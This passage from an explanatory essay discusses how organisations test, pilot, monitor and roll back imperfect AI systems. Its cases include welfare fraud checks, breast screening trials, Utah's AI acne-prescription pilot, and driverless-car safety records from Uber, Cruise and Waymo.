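The score can rank options but can't show that a system is good enough. Suppose an activity depends equally on two abilities. A system with levels of 4 and 1 scores 2, the same as a system with levels of 2 and 2. If the work needs at least 2 on both, the first system will fail. Prunty and colleagues say that their scores don't test for such minimums and don't replace a pilot. They also had to drop two abilities because the language models disagreed about how much of each the questions required. One was remembering to do something later, which an agent needs on a long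 job.

Once it has chosen a task, the organisation should write down what the system may do and how many errors of each kind it will accept. Suppose the welfare agency handles 100,000 honest claims a year and decides to accept no more than ten wrongful stops, or 1 in 10,000. To show that the system meets this limit, it needs about 30,000 honest claims with no wrongful stops, which is roughly four months' worth. It should also set limits for missed fraud and for groups such as people with irregular incomes, and measure its own staff's errors in the same way. It has to do this before it sees any results, or it may judge the trial by whatever went well. HMRC did this when it judged its pilot mainly by the ineligible claims it had found.

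An agency with only 5,000 honest claims a year would need six years to collect the same evidence. It would do better to choose a milder action, such as asking for a payslip while payments continue. If it can accept one unnecessary request in 100, a test on 300 honest claims that produces no unnecessary requests is enough. If experienced caseworkers can't agree on which decisions in a set of files were errors, the agency isn't ready to test the system, because it has no way to count errors.

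### Testing on past cases and then on live ones

The cheapest test is to run the system on the agency's own claims from after the training data ends. Caseworkers should re-investigate a random sample of these claims, because the recorded outcomes may be wrong. The test can show that local claimants differ from those in the vendor's data, or that most of the system's errors affect one group.

A sample too small to show that a system is good enough can still show that it isn't. If the agency can accept one wrongful stop per 10,000 honest claims and finds three in the first 1,000, it should end the test there. A system that met the limit would produce three or more less than once in 5,000 tests of that size.

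A silent trial, in which nobody acts on the system's outputs, can reveal problems that tests on old records miss, such as a data feed that arrives a day late, a form that has recently changed, or far more flags per day than staff can handle.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial of a model built by a team in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 in development, but when the team ran it silently on new patients, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in how often the left or right kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial patients.

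If the hospital had gone straight from development to live use, doctors would have received worthless predictions from a system that had scored well in development. The second and third sets of patients matter as much as the first, because the team had used the first set to find the faults. If a silent trial goes badly, the organisation should repair the system and then run another trial on new cases.

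A silent trial can't show what people will do with the output. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of selective labels, because a patient whom nobody investigates still has no recorded diagnosis.

### Letting people act on the output

A controlled trial measures whether using the system leads to better outcomes than carrying on as before. The agency could randomly choose half of its caseworkers to see the system's scores, then compare wrongful stops, missed fraud and waiting times between the two groups. If claimants do worse when caseworkers see the scores, the agency should stop using them, however accurate they are.

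The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with standard screening. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported on about 80,000 women, randomly divided into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group. The AI group required 44 per cent fewer readings and had a similar rate of false positives.

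A silent trial could not have produced that result, because it depends on how radiologists respond to the scores and marks. The result is evidence only for the arrangement tested, in which a person still read every mammogram. A hospital that wanted the AI to clear low-scoring mammograms on its own would need separate evidence.

### Utah's staged pilot of acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health use AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health, and the app scores the acne and picks a treatment. It can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

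In the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah sets aside certain licensing rules for 12 months while it gathers evidence, but it has not endorsed the product. Nolla can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm, and all parties must approve any change to the agreed protocol in writing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages in which the app gains authority. In the first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the app sends prescriptions itself and physicians review all of them weekly. In the third, physicians review at least 10 per cent each month. HealthDay reports 100 patients in the first stage and 400 in the second, though KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*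 reports about 500 in the second.

According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can advance only if the state approves and its app meets two conditions. The app must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95 per cent of cases, and it must catch every "hard stop", meaning a reason to refuse a patient or refer them to a doctor, such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18.

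If reviewers recognise every error they see, their chance of encountering at least one depends on how common errors are:

| True error rate | At least one in 100 patients | At least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 99 per cent | almost 100 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 63 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |

The first stage will therefore almost certainly expose a badly flawed system, and the first two together should expose an error that affects one patient in 100. Neither stage is likely to reveal an error that affects one in 10,000.

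The condition on hard stops is weaker than it sounds. Suppose ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered one, and the app caught all ten. Only those ten count as trials, so the app could still miss about a quarter of such patients. (The exact formula gives 26 per cent. The rule of three, which is less accurate for so few trials, gives 30 per cent.) The state could learn much more by testing the app on a few hundred invented patients who should trigger a hard stop. The state does plan to have independent auditors stress-test the safeguards.

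A sample of 100 cases also makes the 95 per cent condition an imprecise test. An app whose true rate of agreement with physicians was 92 per cent would have an 18 per cent chance of passing, and one whose true rate was 96 per cent would have a 21 per cent chance of failing. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, Nolla reports agreement of more than 96 per cent in its internal tests. Even if that figure holds in Utah, the app could miss the target by chance.

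Physicians and the app can agree and still be wrong. The agreement rate also treats a choice between two similar creams the same as a missed infection, and physicians who see the app's suggestion first may agree with it too readily. The two independent reviews in the first stage can help detect this influence. If the physicians agree with each other only 90 per cent of the time but with the app 95 per cent of the time, the app may be influencing them.

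In the last stage, physicians will see few of the rare errors. Suppose the app prescribes for 1,000 patients a month, physicians check 100 of those prescriptions, and one prescription in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. The sample has a 10 per cent chance of including that month's error, so physicians would take ten months on average to find the first one. They also review every reported adverse event immediately, but only if patients recognise that something is wrong and report it.

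For these medicines, that may be acceptable. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can stop using a cream. The Utah office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is sensible and consistent with the threshold rule. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, says AI should not practise medicine alone and doubts that it can meet the standards required of humans. The pilot's early stages can test whether it meets those standards in ordinary acne cases, but they are too small to settle the question for rare and serious ones.

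Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes to treat patients as young as 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. Good results for adults with acne would be weak evidence that the system is ready for younger patients. They would be almost no evidence that it is ready for birth control, which has different risks and different reasons to refuse a patient.

Utah has already had to correct this kind of mistake in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covered 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The first stage averaged barely more than one patient per drug, and if most of those patients took common blood pressure tablets,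 many drugs would not have been tested. The state has since changed the agreement so that each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and has removed two drugs from the list.

### Widening authority, monitoring and rollback

Giving a system more cases can reveal errors too rare to appear in a pilot, and show how people behave once they have learned how the system works. The organisation should widen the system's authority slowly enough to see the results of each step before starting the next. HMRC didn't do this when it expanded its Child Benefit check.

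Checks for drift can give an early warning, but the organisation also needs to re-examine a random sample of decisions and decide in advance what result will make it stop. Suppose the agency accepts an error rate of 1 per cent for a minor action and re-checks 500 decisions a month. It should expect about five errors a month. If it stops whenever it finds 11 or more, it will have a false alarm about once every six years, and if the true rate rises to 3 per cent, it will have a nearly 90 per cent chance of noticing in the first month.

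An organisation that finds no errors for months may still be missing some. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises research on organisations that run nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids with few accidents. Their staff study near misses and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. Anyone who sees a problem can halt operations. An agency with these habits would not rely on the rule of three alone. After finding no errors in 30,000 claims, it would also ask whether its checkers could have missed something.

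Dietterich argues that an organisation shouldn't deploy AI where the people around it can't respond to its errors. At 15 public events, face recognition used by the South Wales police identified 234 people wanted on warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, a precision of about 9 per cent. He thinks a police force could cope with even this low precision if staff carefully checked every alarm. But an officer wearing a body camera and facing someone who may be armed can't check. The same software could therefore be ready for use at public events but not in body cameras.

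Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the system, or no longer using the system, when the results are bad. The organisation needs a person on duty with the authority to order it, and an older version that still works with today's data. It also needs a record of which version made each decision and from what information, so that it can find the people already affected by errors.

In Utah, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The app then immediately loses its authority, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. This is a good rule if enough physicians are available. Suppose the app has 1,000 patients a month and two physicians each spend three minutes on every prescription. Full review would take 100 hours a month, compared with five hours for one physician to check a 10 per cent sample. If Nolla has kept only enough staff for the sample,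 it will have to turn patients away. People with acne can usually wait for treatment, but people with sepsis can't, so a similar shortage would be dangerous in a hospital that has stopped training staff to spot it.

The problem is worse for a large office. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims a day and the agency has kept ten caseworkers, who can decide 20 each. After ten working days without the system, 8,000 claims are waiting. The agency can reduce the risk by keeping more staff, arranging to borrow some, or deciding in advance which claims come first. It can also switch the system off for a day occasionally and have staff decide the claims, which maintains their skills and tests whether the plan is realistic. The cost of these measures belongs in the original comparison between the system and the staff, because it may cancel out the system's savings.

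### What the law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must test these systems against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. Organisations that use them must monitor them and suspend use if they find a serious risk. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, credit or a job. The act doesn't apply to military systems.

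None of these duties is in force yet for high-risk systems. An amendment in the summer of 2026 moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay may help developers prepare, particularly as the technical standards were late. Until the duties apply, people in Europe affected by these systems have to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

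In the United States, a memorandum issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, M-25-21, sets the main rules for civilian federal agencies' use of AI. It calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to bring their high-impact systems into compliance or stop using any system that didn't comply.

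An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and small pilots are exempt under certain conditions. The memorandum doesn't bind states or private companies, so it doesn't cover Utah's pilots or a bank's fraud detector.

Neither the European act nor the American memorandum sets a maximum error rate. That is reasonable for rules that cover uses as different as benefits and medical devices, because the right limit depends on how much harm each error does. But it leaves the developer or the agency to decide what is adequate, often without publishing the limit it chose. Utah publishes its agreements, so anyone can look up the 95 per cent target and argue that it is too low.

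## Is it sometimes right to deploy an imperfect system?

Deploying an imperfect system can be right if there is good evidence that it does better than the available alternative. But gathering that evidence takes time, and if the system is better than what people use now, some of them will be harmed while they wait for it.

The case against waiting is that people make mistakes too, so leaving them in charge is also risky. The people harmed by delay are hard to identify. A woman whose cancer a radiologist missed, for example, will probably never learn that a different screening method would have found it. Some faults also appear only in real use, so an organisation may learn little from another year of laboratory tests.

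Driverless cars are the best test of this argument. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven enough miles with nobody at the wheel that its safety record can be compared with theirs.

### Can a company prove a car is safe before releasing it?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

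Even good cars would probably fail that test. A fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have about a 9 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A test that allows for some deaths needs many more miles:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where n is the number of miles, H is the death rate per mile of human drivers and λ is that of the driverless cars. The two constants give 95 per cent confidence in a positive result and an 80 per cent chance of getting one if the cars really are that much safer.

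| What the test has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

The distance grows rapidly as the cars' safety advantage over human drivers shrinks. For cars that are 10 per cent safer, the formula gives about 51 billion miles.

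Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't establish safety before release. They recommended simulations, focused tests and pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. Injuries are a more practical measure than deaths because they are about 70 times as common, but a regulator who relies on them assumes that fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths.

### Would early release save lives?

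Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared three rules for releasing driverless cars to the public, which required the cars to be 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, their model covered 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast they improve. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10 per cent rule saved more lives over 15 years than the stricter rules in nearly all scenarios. Over the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

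That result is less surprising given the model's assumptions. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers from the first day, keep improving, and never provoke a backlash that delays better ones, then waiting can't save lives. The model mainly estimates how many more people die because of waiting when those assumptions hold.

The effect of early release on later progress can matter more than the lives it saves at the start. Suppose driverless cars do a tenth of American driving, and that with only human drivers there would be 32,719 road deaths a year, as in 2013. Cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers would save about 330 lives a year, and cars that are 75 per cent safer would save about 2,450. If the better cars arrive in five years either way, releasing the first version now saves about 1,640 lives. But if an early crash led governments to ban driverless cars, and the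 better ones arrived eight months late, the whole gain would disappear. If early use instead brought the better cars forward by a year, it would save about 2,100 more lives.

The two RAND studies are also hard to apply together. A regulator can't apply the 10 per cent rule without knowing that the cars are 10 per cent safer, and showing that from death rates would take 51 billion miles of driving. Cars that a regulator believes are slightly safer than human drivers might be slightly more dangerous. One reason to require a larger margin is to allow for that uncertainty, and a comparison that treats the cars' safety as known leaves out this benefit.

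### The Uber death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before classifying her for a while as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it treated her as stationary or assumed she was travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from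 a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but by then avoiding a collision needed harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, but it hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

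Uber had accepted false negatives to avoid false positives, and it relied on the operator to catch them. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named this distraction the probable cause and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and it rarely checked its recordings of operators. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and that Arizona had collected no safety data from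 the companies testing there.

The harm caused by delay doesn't justify what Uber did. An experimental car with these faults wasn't saving anyone, and keeping two operators in it for a few more months wouldn't have harmed the public. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber could have found the fault without a crash, by pulling a dummy across a closed test track.

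### Cruise's collision and withdrawal

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was operating cars in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her. According to Cruise's recall report to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

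Many human drivers would also have hit her, but far fewer would have driven on with someone under the car. A test that counted only collisions would not have shown this difference.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports to NHTSA, and that December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. So the assumption of no backlash is doubtful. But the damage was mostly limited to the companies responsible, since Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and expanded. Cruise might have recovered if it had been open with the regulators from the start.

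### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95 per cent fewer |
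| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82 per cent fewer |

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, and counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent.

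An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reached similar results by another method. IIHS read descriptions of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The judgments were subjective and Waymo supplied the mileage figures, but IIHS was not evaluating its own product.

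The size of the benefit in any one city is much less certain. The institute found only 35 per cent fewer crashes in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. But Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two comparisons cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the institute's low figure for San Francisco.

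Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the ordinary traffic Waymo is compared with includes old cars and distracted drivers, so its results may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. This answers much of the objection about old cars, though Waymo carried out the study jointly with the insurer Swiss Re. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall statistics can be used as publicity that plays down unusual failures.

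Waymo's safety record is also hard to compare with that of human drivers because nearly half of its miles in California now carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off in empty cars too, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. But someone who drives to work makes no empty trips, so crashes per mile with a passenger aboard may be the fairer measure. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, still 64 per cent below the human figure of 3.8.

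Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to show a lower death rate than human drivers. *Data*, a news article about its record in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist's death in September 2025. The motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit them. Even if that were the only death in 271.3 million miles, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for American drivers in the RAND study. Waymo's very low number of serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, but that evidence is indirect.

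### Faults that survived a repair

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have recently had their most serious problems. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, it paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, and recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June. It resumed freeway rides in July and expanded its service in August.

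On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. The state found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" to public safety (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country and issued two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for police hand signals. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

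In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In one case in Austin, a student was crossing the street. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

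None of the November freeway incidents injured anyone, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its larger fleet has more crashes in total. Waymo's cars seem to be improving overall. But the company twice deployed a repair and the same kind of failure continued, which suggests that use doesn't reliably lead to improvement.

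On present evidence, Waymo's service on city streets is justified. The case for its freeway service was much weaker, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a comparison with human drivers, and success on city streets doesn't establish that its cars are safe on freeways. California's decision to ban one and allow the other matches the evidence well.

### Formulas and breast screening

The argument for deploying an imperfect system now is stronger when human experts are less accurate than people think. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did about as well as the experts or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove, Meehl and colleagues analysed 136 such studies and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent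 more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent.

A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while an expert's answer may depend on tiredness or on the previous case. Meehl also recognised that a formula should sometimes be overruled, for example when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but he has just broken his leg. His findings don't excuse using a formula that nobody has compared with an alternative, such as the very simple one used in Robodebt.

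The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported breast screening with standard screening, and its latest results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cover nearly 106,000 women. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard screening. Chance could explain that difference, since the results are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. But the researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent, and the results met that standard.

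AI-supported screening detected about 81 per cent of the cancers, compared with 74 per cent for standard screening. It still missed nearly one in five, but a health service that waited for a system that missed none would meanwhile keep one that missed more and took far more of its radiologists' time. The trial hasn't shown that fewer women die with AI-supported screening, and some of the additional cancers it detected might never have caused harm.

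### Who takes the risk?

Women in the Swedish trial could opt out, and robotaxi passengers choose to get in, but Elaine Herzberg had no such choice. Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would also rule out ordinary traffic, since nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept human drivers. A more reasonable requirement is that people who can't refuse the risk should not end up worse off. Waymo's figures suggest it meets this requirement fairly well, with 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists. Uber had no comparable evidence. Its tests would have benefited the company and its future customers, while people crossing the road in Tempe took part of the risk. An elected government can accept some risk on the public's behalf, but Arizona didn't even require companies to apply for permission.

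Deaths that a safer car would have prevented are as irreversible as deaths the car causes, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to wait, though many people see it as one. A company can limit the harm from hidden flaws by starting with a small fleet. If a flaw causes one serious crash per million miles, a fleet driving 20,000 miles a week will have about one such crash a year, while a fleet driving four million miles a week will have about four a week, and may have dozens before engineers understand the problem. A small fleet is also easier to stop, because a city that has come to depend on robotaxis may have few taxi drivers left to replace them.

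"Better on average" is too low a standard when the average includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers account for 2 per cent of the miles, the death rate for everyone else is only about 60 per cent of the average. A car 10 per cent safer than average would then be about one and a half times as dangerous as a sober driver. If sober drivers were the first to switch, releasing the car could increase deaths, contrary to the RAND model's projections. Waymo's reduction in injuries is large enough that its cars would probably still be safer than sober drivers.

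Average safety can also improve while a particular group becomes less safe. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, says that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not overreact to a single viral video. That is good advice for estimating how often the cars crash, but road workers make up a tiny share of the people a car passes, so the average would barely change if the cars became much more dangerous to them. Three cars driving into the same closed construction zone is strong evidence of a shared fault, even though nobody was hurt.
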